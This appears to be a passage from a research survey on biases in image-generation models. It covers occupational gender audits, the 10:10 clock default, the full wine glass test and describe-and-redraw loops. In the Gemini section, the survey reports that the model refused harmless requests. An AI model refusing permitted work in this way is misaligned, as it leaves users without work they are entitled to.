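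Some job names are also ambiguous. "Cleaner" covers janitors, who are about 29 per cent women in the US, and housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89 per cent women. Gupta and Brown used a combined figure of 46 per cent. "Scientist" covers physicists, about 20 per cent women, and psychologists, about 75 per cent. If a model has learned that "scientist" means someone at a laboratory bench, the right comparison is with laboratory scientists. The choice of comparison can change the size of a gap by tens of percentage points. The models under-represented women among cleaners whichever figure is used, because only 8 to 20 per cent of the cleaners they drew were women.

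The choice of country also matters. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five models with German employment statistics and found no exaggeration, unlike earlier comparisons with US figures. DALL-E 3 drew men and women equally often, and FLUX.1-dev, probably the "Flux" of the larger audit, drew slightly more women than men.

This doesn't show that the models fit Germany better. The comparison used only a few broad sectors, and the researchers had to match their 151 occupations to these by hand. A model that drew only male engineers and only female laboratory assistants could match a technical sector's average exactly and still be wrong about both jobs. Some of the German prompts also used feminine job titles that specify a woman, such as "Buchhalterin" (female accountant), which raises the share of women in any average that includes those prompts.

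### Comparing the pictures with the captions

Audits of output alone can include closed systems. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Most evidence on how a model's output differs from its training data comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data are public.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LAION for 62 occupations. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They also drew a random sample of 500 training pictures whose captions contained the job title. CLIP labelled the gender, and the researchers kept only pictures with a single face and a confident label. If $G$ is the percentage of women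 in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

Women appear in 25 per cent of the training pictures of engineers and 10 per cent of the generated ones, so the generated pictures are 15 points further from an even split between men and women. This amplification averaged 12.57 points over all occupations and prompts.

The captions account for much of this. Women appear in 40 per cent of the training pictures of engineers whose captions mention gender, but in 10 per cent of those whose captions don't, the same share as in the generated pictures. The prompt didn't mention gender either, so the model produced the kind of picture that usually goes with such captions. Seshadri and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears within its subgroups.

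The subgroups differ because of reporting bias, the habit of mentioning what is unexpected. For mechanics, 68 per cent of the pictures of women had captions that gave the gender, compared with 30 per cent of the pictures of men. If 20 out of 100 photographs of mechanics show women, removing those whose captions mention gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so women's share falls from 20 to about 10 per cent. A model that had learned the data perfectly would therefore draw women about 10 per cent of the time for "a mechanic".

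Seshadri and colleagues then made the captions and prompts progressively more alike. In one step, they kept only the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. This helps with words like "president". In randomly sampled captions, it often means the head of a company or society, but the generated pictures nearly always show a head of state.

| Training pictures used for comparison | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
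|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the job title | Four standard prompts | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | Four standard prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | Four standard prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest captions without gender words | Four standard prompts | 4.35 |
| Any caption with the job title | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Captions without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

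The figure of 0.68 partly reflects the model following gender words in captions, such as "female mechanic". When captions included such words, its pictures matched the original in 98 per cent of cases. The 2.05 points for captions without gender words are better evidence that the model follows its data closely.

The 4.35 points that remained with ordinary prompts varied with the wording, from 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For two of the four prompts, the remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Wording can even reverse the result for a single job. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, but "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women.

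In these averages, amplification in one occupation can cancel a reduction in another, although most occupations were close to the line of no change when the captions served as prompts. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations where the data lean towards one gender and the model towards the other, so their average excludes the most complete mismatches. They searched 2.3 billion captioned pictures, far more than the 160 million that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* gives for this version's training set. CLIP labelled the pictures and also encoded the prompts for Stable Diffusion, so a bias in CLIP could affect either side of the comparison, and its training data are secret. Guidance, which strengthens whatever distinguishes a prompt, might explain part of the remaining difference, but the experiment did not vary it.

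Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, had found more amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared its output with 1.8 million LAION pictures of about 150 occupations. The gender imbalance was larger in the output for 56 per cent of the occupations, about the same for 22 per cent and smaller for 22 per cent. They chose the LAION pictures by how well the image matched the occupation, whatever the caption said about gender, so their reference should include pictures captioned "female mechanic", which a neutral prompt doesn't call up. Given Seshadri and colleagues' evidence, this choice of reference probably explains some of the 56 per cent.

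The prompt "an engineer" still produces a far smaller share of women than appears in the web's pictures of engineers. Given the caption results, adding more photographs of women engineers would help little if their captions all said "female engineer", but rewriting the captions might help without any new photographs.

### Labelling two hundred million people

The comparisons so far rest on samples for a few dozen or a few hundred jobs. Girrbach and colleagues labelled every person they could find in LAION-400M. A detection network drew boxes around 277 million people. The researchers dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones. About 200 million boxes remained.

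The researchers built the gender classifier in two stages. Three vision-language models each labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers then kept 100,000 examples, nearly all of which the three models agreed on, and trained a smaller classifier on them to label everything else. In a check against two human annotators on 648 pictures, it never confused men with women, but it sometimes guessed the gender of a mostly hidden person from their clothes. Ethnicity was much harder to classify, and although the classifier agreed with people about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.638 and 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement), neither figure is high.

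About 42 per cent of the boxes show men and 35 per cent women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. White people are the largest ethnic group, at about 28 per cent of boxes, roughly four times the share of the next largest. More than half of the boxes show too little to tell a person's ethnicity. Pictures with crime-related words in their captions show men 57 per cent more often than the collection as a whole, Black people 51 per cent more often, and Middle Eastern people three times as often.

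To measure how much of this reaches a model, Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for kinds of people, including occupations such as "sailor" and roles such as "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it and computed the share of women among pictures that showed only women or only men. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with phrases like "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable pictures per word, and computed the same share. A linear fit between the two shares had an $R^2$ of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP models, $R^2$ ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the test pictures.

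Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predict 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias. The percentage refers to variation between words. The line accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in women's share across words such as "sailor", "nurse" and "homeowner". This doesn't mean that 64 per cent of the missing women were already missing from the data. If a model drew half as many women as the data contain for every word, all the points would lie on a straight line and $R^2$ would be 1, even though the model had removed half the women. The fit therefore shows that the data largely determine which words go with women, but not whether the model amplifies the imbalance.

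The remaining third or so has several possible sources:

- A word can pick up a gender indirectly. If "sailor" often appears beside a second word that mostly accompanies men, the model may link "sailor" with men through that word. The fit counts only direct pairings.
- The relation between data and model is somewhat curved, but allowing for this raised $R^2$ by only one to three percentage points.
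- The count used all captions with a word, including those that also gave the gender, and the prompts never did. Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that this matters.
- Stable Diffusion learned from parts of the larger LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to have similar proportions.
- With about 100 pictures per word, chance moves women's share by several points.

The remainder would also include the model's own amplification, which the fit can't separate from the rest. And a correlation doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the data. Girrbach and colleagues suggest testing this by training on rebalanced data, especially for ethnicity, where there were too few pictures of non-white people to reach a conclusion.

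### Imbalance and stereotype

Many audits, and the amplification formula above, treat an even split as neutral. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, object that this confuses imbalance with stereotype. A stereotype is a general belief about a group, and an imbalance can go against it. If a model drew mostly women for "a doctor", its pictures would be imbalanced, but they would contradict the stereotype that doctors are men.

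Their stereotype score for an attribute is

$$\Psi = \max(0,\; P - P^*)$$

where $P$ is the attribute's share in the generated pictures and $P^*$ its share in the real group. The score is positive only if the pictures show the stereotypical attribute too often. About 0.2 per cent of Iranians wear a turban, and the three models tested put one on 27, 69 and 38 per cent of the people they drew as Iranian. An audit that took an even split as its ideal would find the second model's pictures too full of turbans and those of the other two not full enough.

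For occupations, the two measures can rank the same results very differently. The table applies both to Gupta and Brown's figures.

| Occupation | Men in the US workforce (%) | Men in the pictures (%) | Distance from an even split (points) | Excess of men over the workforce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 96 | 97–100 | 47–50 | 1–4 |
| Scientist | 52 | 82–99 | 32–49 | 30–47 |
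| Nurse | 13 | 35–42 | 8–15 | 22–29 |

The pictures of construction workers are the furthest of the three sets from an even gender split, but they nearly match the actual workforce. The pictures of nurses are the closest to an even split because they show far more men than the workforce does. This surplus runs against the stereotype of the job, so an auditor would count it as a stereotype only when testing for the broader assumption that any worker is a man. The score therefore depends on which attributes the auditor checks, and Dehdashtian and colleagues had a language model propose the list.

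The score also depends on knowing the real share. Where Dehdashtian and colleagues had no statistics, they treated the attribute as a free choice and assumed a share of 50 per cent. They did this for sombreros on Mexicans, which makes the score far too lenient. Stable Diffusion 3 put a sombrero on 17.6 per cent of the people it drew as Mexican and scored zero.

Their results for doctors show that a correction for a general prompt may not carry over to more specific ones. Stable Diffusion 3 drew 78 per cent men for "doctor", compared with 93 per cent for both Stable Diffusion 2 and FLUX.1. But it drew 98 per cent men for "Indian doctor" and 100 per cent for "Iranian doctor". The researchers suspect that the developers had balanced the data for doctors in general, and note that nobody could collect balanced pictures for every combination of job and nationality.

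### Which distribution a model should match

Counting can show how far a model is from a target, but not what the target should be. Matching the training data is the easiest target to justify technically, because training pushes the model towards it. It is therefore a good test of whether the model works as designed, but it has little support as a goal for the pictures themselves. When a company says its model merely reflects its data, as Stability AI did, it explains where a skew comes from but not why anyone should want it.

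The argument for matching generated portraits to the actual workforce is accuracy. A viewer who sees a thousand generated scientists should not conclude that hardly any scientists are women, and an even split between men and women would mislead viewers about construction workers. But someone must still choose which country and year to match, and there is no obvious choice for a model with users everywhere. Workforce statistics also reflect both past exclusion and present preferences, and a publisher of children's books may have good reasons not to repeat the current proportions.

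Friedrich and colleagues define fairness as an even split, so a picture of a firefighter should be as likely to show a woman as a man. This definition needs no census data and favours no group. It works fairly well for two genders but poorly for categories without natural boundaries, because each group's share depends on how many groups are listed. White people would appear in 25 per cent of the pictures under the four ethnic labels that Klassert and colleagues used, and in 14 per cent under the seven in the LAION-400M annotations.

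Friedrich and colleagues also propose a method, Fair Diffusion, that leaves the decision to the user. It looks up each prompt in a table of concepts that need correcting, then adds a further guidance term to the sampling that pushes the picture towards, say, "female" and away from "male", or the reverse. It chooses the direction for each picture at random, with probabilities the user sets, so the same model can serve people with different ideas of fairness. Friedrich and colleagues argue that this gives users back some control from the few companies able to train such models.

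Letting users choose helps casting directors, textbook editors and researchers get the different things they need, but developers still have to set a default. Most people will type "a scientist" without setting anything, so the pictures they share will depend on a proportion that the developer chose or inherited from the data. For these users, the workforce seems the most defensible default for present-day jobs, because people can at least check it for errors. The audits can't settle the question, though, because it is about values.

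### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app is an example of a developer applying one default too widely. In early February 2024, Google added a feature, built on its Imagen 2 model, that generated pictures of people. Within three weeks, users had posted pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white American Founding Fathers (MobileSyrup, 2024). Critics objected that the pictures often played down or left out white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Google paused the feature on 22 February.

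The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google's stated aim was close to the case for an even split. Gemini's users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a note that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

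Raghavan does not say how the tuning worked, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed the model's weights, the users' prompts or both. The error in the tuning's target is clearer. Neither "football players" nor "German soldiers in 1943" states an ethnicity, but the second implies one. A system needs historical information to tell the two apart, and a rule that checks only whether the prompt names an ethnicity will treat them alike. Matching the historical population would have avoided the mistakes with historical prompts, but it would not have helped with the football players, where Google had found a real weakness in earlier models.

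### Selecting pictures to fit a stated target

*Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that lets the user choose the target proportions, without taking a position on which are right. The method generates more pictures than needed and returns a selection that matches those proportions. It needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works with closed systems.

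The exact version has three steps:

1. Draw a list of attributes at random from the target. For four pictures and a target of half women, the list might be woman, man, woman, woman.
2. Generate pictures one at a time, and label each with a classifier, until there are enough to fill the list.
3. Return one picture for each entry.

The number of pictures that must be generated depends on how rarely the model produces the required ones. Suppose a model draws women in 10 per cent of its pictures of scientists, and a user wants one picture with an even chance of showing a woman or a man. Half the time the target is a woman, which takes ten attempts on average, and half the time it is a man, which takes about 1.1. The average is 5.6 pictures generated for each one returned. A version of the method that stops early and accepts a small mismatch needs fewer. In a simulation with eight groups, it removed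 most of the mismatch by generating about twice as many pictures as it returned.

Selection can't supply a kind of picture that the model never generates. Jiang and colleagues asked the model HiDream for 1,000 headshots of "a person working in medicine or healthcare" and sorted them into 16 groups by gender, age and ethnicity. Only three groups appeared, all young women. Asking the model to choose a group at random raised the number to five, again all women. When the researchers instead chose a group at random and named it in each prompt, all 16 groups appeared, and 97.4 per cent of the pictures matched the request. Selection corrected the remaining mismatch almost completely, but required generating about three pictures for each one returned, or five with another model, Flux.

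Pictures of several people were much harder. When HiDream was asked for three medical workers with a specified mix of genders, ages and ethnicities, only 22 per cent of its pictures had that mix. But 62 per cent had one of the eight mixes allowed by the target, so some pictures without the requested mix could still be selected for a different entry on the list.

The method changes only how often each group appears. If a model gives all its women doctors the same face and smile, selecting more women will only add more of those faces. Like the audits, the method depends on a classifier's guesses. It also would not have prevented Google's mistake, because if a user or company set an even ethnic split for German soldiers of 1943, the method would produce one.

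## Clocks that show ten past ten

A running analogue clock shows each of the 720 minutes in its twelve-hour cycle for the same length of time, so the real distribution is known. The angles of the two hands show whether a picture matches the time requested in the prompt. Audits of occupations, by contrast, depend on a choice of country and year, and on a classifier's prediction of each person's gender.

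The times shown in photographs of clocks are distributed very differently, because sellers pose the clocks. *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen et al., 2017) reports that advertisers nearly always set watches to 8:20 in the 1920s and 1930s, but have commonly used 10:10 since the 1950s. Both poses are symmetrical and leave the logo visible, but the hands resemble a smile at 10:10 and a sad mouth at 8:20. The researchers photographed 20 watches at 10:10, 8:20 and 11:30 and showed the pictures to 46 people, who found the 10:10 setting the most pleasant. None of them noticed that the watches showed only three times. According to The Naked Watchmaker's *Why Watches in Ads Are Always Set to 10:10*, 97 of the 100 best-selling men's dress watches on Amazon showed 10:10.

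### Four ways of asking

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested 52 models available through Magnific, a commercial platform. Every picture had to show three identical wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks in a row. The prompts came in four versions:

- The prompt gave no time.
- The prompt gave three times in digits: 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in an order that changed between rounds.
- The prompt described where each hand points. For 2:35, the hour hand is seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3 and the minute hand is on the 7.
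- The prompt gave the same description and came with a simple drawing of the three dials with their hands in place.

The 20 current models received all four versions of the prompt, and the 32 older ones only the version without a time. Two AI models read the position of each hand, with no information about the prompt or which model had made the picture. A third AI model, and in a few cases Cazzaniga, settled disagreements. Including a pilot and a repeat on a second platform, the two AI models read 1,799 pictures. A clock was correct if its minute hand was within five minutes of the target and its hour hand within 0.6 hours. The definition of 10:10 was similarly loose, but a running clock would meet it only about 1 per cent of the time.

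When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 per cent of the 276 pictures from the 52 models. The table gives the results for the 20 current models.

| Prompt | All three clocks correct (%) | All three clocks at 10:10 (%) | Single clocks at 10:10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | | 69 | 74 |
| Time in digits | 34 | 21 | 25 |
| Hands described in words | 30 | 18 | 22 |
| Description and drawing | 75 | 2 | 5 |

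Two of the models do not accept a drawing. For the other 18, the share of fully correct pictures was 38 per cent with digits and 75 per cent with the drawing. Describing the hands in words worked no better than giving the digits. Twelve of the same models scored on the second platform within a few points of their results on Magnific.

Using AI models to read the clocks is risky because some of them also tend to answer 10:10. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave such models real photographs of clocks, none of which showed 10:10. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73 per cent of them, and GPT-5 for 20 per cent. Cazzaniga used newer models and asked for the position of each hand instead of the time. These readers could recognise other times, since they put only 5 per cent of the clocks made with a drawing at 10:10. They agreed on 96 per cent of the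 clocks, but they could share some mistakes, and nobody has yet checked a sample of the agreed readings by eye.

### An unrequested default and an unmet request

When a prompt gives no time, a model that draws a clock at 10:10 may match its training photographs but not the real world, like a model that draws few women as scientists because its photographs show few. If the prompt asks for 2:35 and the model still draws 10:10, it has failed to follow the prompt, regardless of its training photographs.

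Cazzaniga's results for individual models show that either failure can occur without the other.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 with no time given (of 27) | Fully correct with digits (of 9 pictures) | Fully correct with words (of 9) | Fully correct with drawing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
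| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When prompts gave the time in digits, the 20 models drew it correctly in 34 per cent of pictures on average, but three models got all nine pictures right and 11 got none right. MAI Image 2.5 and two versions of Flux.2 set every clock to 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, digits or a description. Seedream 5 Pro strongly favoured 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but drew the correct time whenever the prompt gave it in digits. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10 by default, yet it never got all three clocks right from text alone.

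A default can also change between versions of a model. When the prompt gave no time, two early GPT image models set all nine of their clocks to 10:10, while GPT 1.5 set none of its clocks to that time. Each model made only three pictures.

In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (November 2026), Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues measured which time models draw most often when prompts ask for many different times. The most common time was 10:10 for Flux.2 (48.0 per cent of readable clocks), Gemini Nano Banana (47.0 per cent), Stable Diffusion 3.5 (33.7 per cent) and Flux.1 (26.2 per cent). Because the prompts specified times, these figures reflect how often models drew 10:10 instead of the requested time, not how often they draw it when no time is given.

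They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 for clocks showing 48 different times, one for every quarter of an hour. Both hands were within 6 degrees of the right position (one minute mark for the minute hand) in fewer than 1 per cent of the pictures. A clock set to a random time would pass this test about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the requested time had practically no effect on the hands.

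### Captions that hardly ever give the time

To draw a clock at 2:35 on request, a model must have learned to match that time in the text with the position of the hands. Sellers rarely state the time in captions for watches, and neither do people who photograph station clocks. Even if 100,000 training captions gave the time correctly, there would be only about 140 for each minute of the 12-hour cycle. Without such examples, the denoiser's prediction depends largely on the rest of the prompt, and words like "wristwatch" and "product photograph" are associated with 10:10. Captions mention gender and colour far more often, which probably explains why Stable Diffusion drew women when a caption included "female mechanic" and why naming a colour removed most of the colour shift in faster models.

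In six pictures from Cazzaniga's pilot, the model wrote the requested time on the dial, in the date window or in place of a numeral, but left the hands at 10:10. The model therefore processed the digits in the prompt but treated them as text to draw. It may have learned to do this from pictures of posters and timetables, where a time in the caption often appears as printed text.

Text-to-image models also have trouble with rare combinations in images other than clocks. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested models on prompts with rules that contradict the real world. Every model scored lower on these than on ordinary prompts, and the models had difficulty combining visual features that seldom occur together. Scores improved when the prompts used different names for the objects and their features, which suggests that a familiar name tends to make a model produce the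 familiar picture.

### Where the habit comes from

Cazzaniga measured how hard the default is to change, not how it arose. Advertising photographs are the obvious explanation, but there is little evidence about the training data. Monochrome Watches' *The 10:10 Position of Hands is so Deeply Rooted in Watchmaking* quotes the philosopher Ned Block, who says that 10:10 dominates pictures of clocks on the web. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same point with the results of an internet search. Neither source includes a count of the clocks in a training set, so we can't tell whether the models reproduce the share of 10:10 in their data or amplify it.

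Post-training could also strengthen the tendency. Karim and colleagues' participants liked watches better at 10:10, so a reward model trained on people's choices might give higher scores to images of watches set to that time. Cazzaniga's prompts may matter too, because they were for product shots and clean, minimal interiors, where posed clocks are probably most common. A prompt for an old clock on a railway platform might produce 10:10 less often.

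The best evidence that training data can remove this bias comes from models that read clocks. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic pictures of measuring instruments, including clocks that showed all times equally often. Its share of "10:10" answers on real photographs fell from 23.7 to 3.4 per cent. This supports, but doesn't prove, the idea that the bias came from training pictures that showed some times more often than others. Models that draw clocks may also behave differently.

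### The full wine glass

People who test image models often ask for a glass of wine filled to the brim. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models, includes this request among its tests. Its *All benchmarks* says that almost every wine photograph in training data shows a glass a third full, but gives no count.

The wine glass differs from the clock because people really do fill wine glasses only partway. A model that draws a glass one-third full for "a glass of wine" matches both the photographs and the world, so only an explicit and precise request for a full glass can reveal a problem. In *Follow Up*, a post from March 2026, a user reported asking Nano Banana 2 for a "full glass of wine" and getting what most restaurants would call full, with space left below the rim. Since that was a reasonable reading of the prompt, the user then wrote a longer one that ruled out any gap.

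Patterson (2025), in *i asked chatgpt for full glass of wine*, reports that ChatGPT could draw the full glass by March 2025, when Imagen 3, Grok 3 and Flux still failed. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) collected failures by closed models on similar prompts, such as a cup of coffee filled to the brim and a completely full egg carton or car park. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the models fail.

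It is harder to establish how well the leading models do today. OpenRouter's comparison covers 39 image models, according to Plushcap's *openrouter image benchmarks see the capabilities of every model*, but it shows their pictures side by side without scoring them, so there is no success rate to compare with the 34 per cent for clocks.

Güzelant and colleagues measured a related case, using prompts that asked for a given percentage of a pizza, pie or other round object. The four older models came within ten percentage points of the requested amount in about 20 per cent of pictures, the same rate as a model that always drew exactly half of the object.

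### What moves the hands

Most of the models that failed with text can draw hands at other angles when given the drawing. MAI Image 2.5 went from no fully correct pictures to nine out of nine with the same weights, so its difficulty was in turning the words into angles. Some models also copied the drawing's plain, flat look, which may explain part of the gain, since a plainer dial may be easier to draw or to read.

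Further training can teach a model to set the hands to a requested time. Güzelant and colleagues replaced the time in the prompt with two special tokens, one for each hand, which a small network computes from the hands' angles. They trained this network and a small add-on to Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,406 pictures of clocks that covered nearly all 720 times. Both hands were within 6 degrees of the requested position in 63 to 78 per cent of pictures, depending on which automatic reader judged them, and in 75 per cent of a sample read by people. Results varied considerably between training runs, mainly because the model sometimes swapped the two hands.

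Captions that give the time may not be enough alone. When Güzelant and colleagues trained an add-on for the same model with the time in the captions, accuracy stayed below 1 per cent. They kept the text encoder fixed, and it may not represent "7:15" in a form that the denoiser can turn into hand angles. A model trained from the start on accurate captions, with a better text encoder, might do much better.

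GPT 2.5 Sunburst and Seedream 5 Pro got every clock right from the digits, so a written time can be enough. Cazzaniga's experiment can't show whether their developers achieved this with better captions, more varied pictures of clocks or some other change.

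## Pictures described and redrawn a hundred times

When a prompt asks for a clock without giving a time, the picture shows which time the model draws by default. To find a model's defaults more generally, researchers can run a loop without people. One model draws a picture, a second describes it in words, and the first draws a new picture from the description alone. Artists used such loops before researchers measured them. *Mimesis and Machinic Agency* (Negueruela del Castillo, Neri and Ballesteros Zapata, 2024) points to a 2017 video installation by Jake Elwes.

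### Seven hundred runs

The largest experiment of this kind is in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025). Stable Diffusion XL drew the pictures and LLaVA, an open vision-language model, described them. A language model first wrote 100 starting prompts of up to 30 words each, and a program then tried 2,000 times to replace the least distinctive prompt with a more distinctive one.

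In each round, Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture with a guidance strength of 7.5. LLaVA had to describe it "in vivid, artistic terms" in at most 50 words, and its answer became the next prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds. The researchers repeated all 100 runs at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs. Temperature controls how random a language model's word choices are.

One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures went from a man in front of a newspaper to people reading in a library, then to grander and grander libraries, and finally to a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, cathedral interiors, city streets at night or palaces. The researchers call the result "visual elevator music".

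The distance between two texts measures how much their meanings differ, on a scale where 0 means the same and values near 1 mean unrelated. The final descriptions were 0.85 to 0.87 away from the starting prompts. The distance between consecutive descriptions settled after about 20 rounds, at about 0.13 at low temperatures and 0.22 at high ones. Temperature therefore affected how much the descriptions changed from one round to the next but had little effect on where a run ended.

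When the researchers sorted all 700 final descriptions into groups, 12 groups fitted best, but this number is approximate. They had to set the number of groups themselves, and chose the point at which adding more stopped helping much. Applied to the descriptions from one temperature at a time, the same rule gave between 14 and 20 groups, although part of the collection can't contain more motifs than the whole. Some groups are also broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light. The request for vivid, artistic language probably encouraged storms and cathedrals.

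To check that the drift did not depend on one pair of models, the researchers combined four generators with four describers and ran each pair 40 times. The runs again ended in groups of similar pictures, with slight differences between pairs. The choice of describer accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the choice of generator for 0.2 per cent. This comparison favours the describer because it measures only the text, which the describer writes.

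In some runs of 1,000 rounds, the picture from round 100 kept coming back. Others stayed with one motif for a while and then suddenly moved to another. The researchers looked at only a few such runs, so nobody knows how often this happens.

### What the loop measures

Imagine a collection of captioned pictures and two models that have learned it perfectly. Given a caption $d$, the generator draws each picture $x$ as often as it occurs with that caption. Given a picture, the describer writes each caption as often as it occurs with that picture. Alternating between the two is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution by drawing one part at a time while holding the other fixed. If the pictures in one round follow the collection's distribution $p(x)$, so do those in the next:

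$$\sum_{x,d} p(x)\,p(d\mid x)\,p(x'\mid d)=p(x')$$

If every motif can eventually lead to every other, then over a long run each motif appears in proportion to its share of the collection, whatever the starting prompt.

Suppose 60 per cent of the pictures in a collection show lighthouses and 40 per cent show kitchens. Nine captions in ten name the subject, and the tenth says only "a warm light in the evening". Given the vague caption, the generator draws lighthouses and kitchens in the same proportions as the collection. A lighthouse therefore becomes a kitchen in $0.1\times0.4$, or 4 per cent, of rounds, and a kitchen becomes a lighthouse in $0.1\times0.6$, or 6 per cent. In the long run, the share of lighthouses is $6/(6+4)$, or 60 per cent, as in the collection.

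The table shows what happens when one of the models is no longer exact.

| Change | Lighthouse to kitchen, per round | Kitchen to lighthouse, per round | Long-run share of lighthouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | 60% |
| Generator draws a lighthouse for 90% of vague captions | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Generator always draws a lighthouse for vague captions | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Describer is vague about half of all pictures | 20% | 30% | 60% |
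| Describer is vague about half of the kitchens but only a tenth of the lighthouses | 4% | 30% | 88% |

Sharpening the generator raises the share of the more common motif. If the generator always picks the likelier subject, every run ends on a lighthouse and stays there, even if the original majority was tiny. A describer that drops detail equally often for both motifs affects only the speed of change, not the balance between them. Kirby (2017) reports in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* that a tighter limit on what each learner hears also speeds up change in simulations of language passing between generations. But if the describer drops more detail from kitchens, the balance shifts, because the generator still responds to vague captions as before.

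The real loop differs from the exact case because Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA learned from different data, guidance sharpened the generator, and 50 words cannot hold every detail of a picture. The final motifs therefore reflect the combined effect of both models and the instruction. Hintze and colleagues suspect that stock photographs and tourist pictures are overrepresented in the training data, and suggest repeating the loop with models trained on different collections. Until someone does that, the share of runs that end on lighthouses is weak evidence of the share of lighthouses in the data.

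A run that stays on one motif for 1,000 rounds may still leave it. If only one caption in a thousand were vague, two exact models would stay on lighthouses for an average of 2,500 rounds before switching abruptly to another subject, such as a kitchen.

### Chains of learners

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains in which each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, infers the language behind them and produces sentences for the next. Each learner starts with the same kind of prior, a probability for each language before hearing any sentences, and updates it with Bayes' rule. If learners pick a language at random according to their updated probabilities, the chain converges to the prior, meaning that the probability of finding a learner with a given language approaches that language's prior probability. Hearing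 more sentences slows this down but doesn't change the result.

Learners who always pick the most probable language can exaggerate their prior. In one of the paper's examples, two languages agree on half of all objects and speakers make errors 5 per cent of the time. With a prior of 60 per cent for the first language, learners who pick at random in proportion to probability end up speaking it 60 per cent of the time, while learners who pick the most probable language end up speaking it about 95 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent figure is the same for any prior between 50 and 95 per cent. A loop of models that favour likely outputs can therefore turn a slight preference into an overwhelming one, and we can't tell from its results how slight the preference was.

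Chains of people drift too. In an experiment cited by Hintze and colleagues, people passed on mathematical relationships, and the chains moved towards straight rising lines wherever they began. *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to the picture loop, in which 348 people passed on patterns of red and white squares on a 7-by-7 grid. In 100 chains, each person had five seconds to memorise a pattern and then redrew it. In another 100, people alternately described a pattern in words and drew one from a description.

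If people had the same prior for pictures as for words, both kinds of chain would produce the same patterns in the long run, but the chains that passed through words produced simpler patterns, often checkerboards, squares and stripes, which are easy to describe. When GPT-4 did the same tasks, adding words changed the complexity of its patterns less, and the researchers conclude that it relies on language even when copying a picture directly. The human chains had ten steps each and may not have reached their long-run distribution, but they show that describing a picture can itself favour certain kinds of picture.

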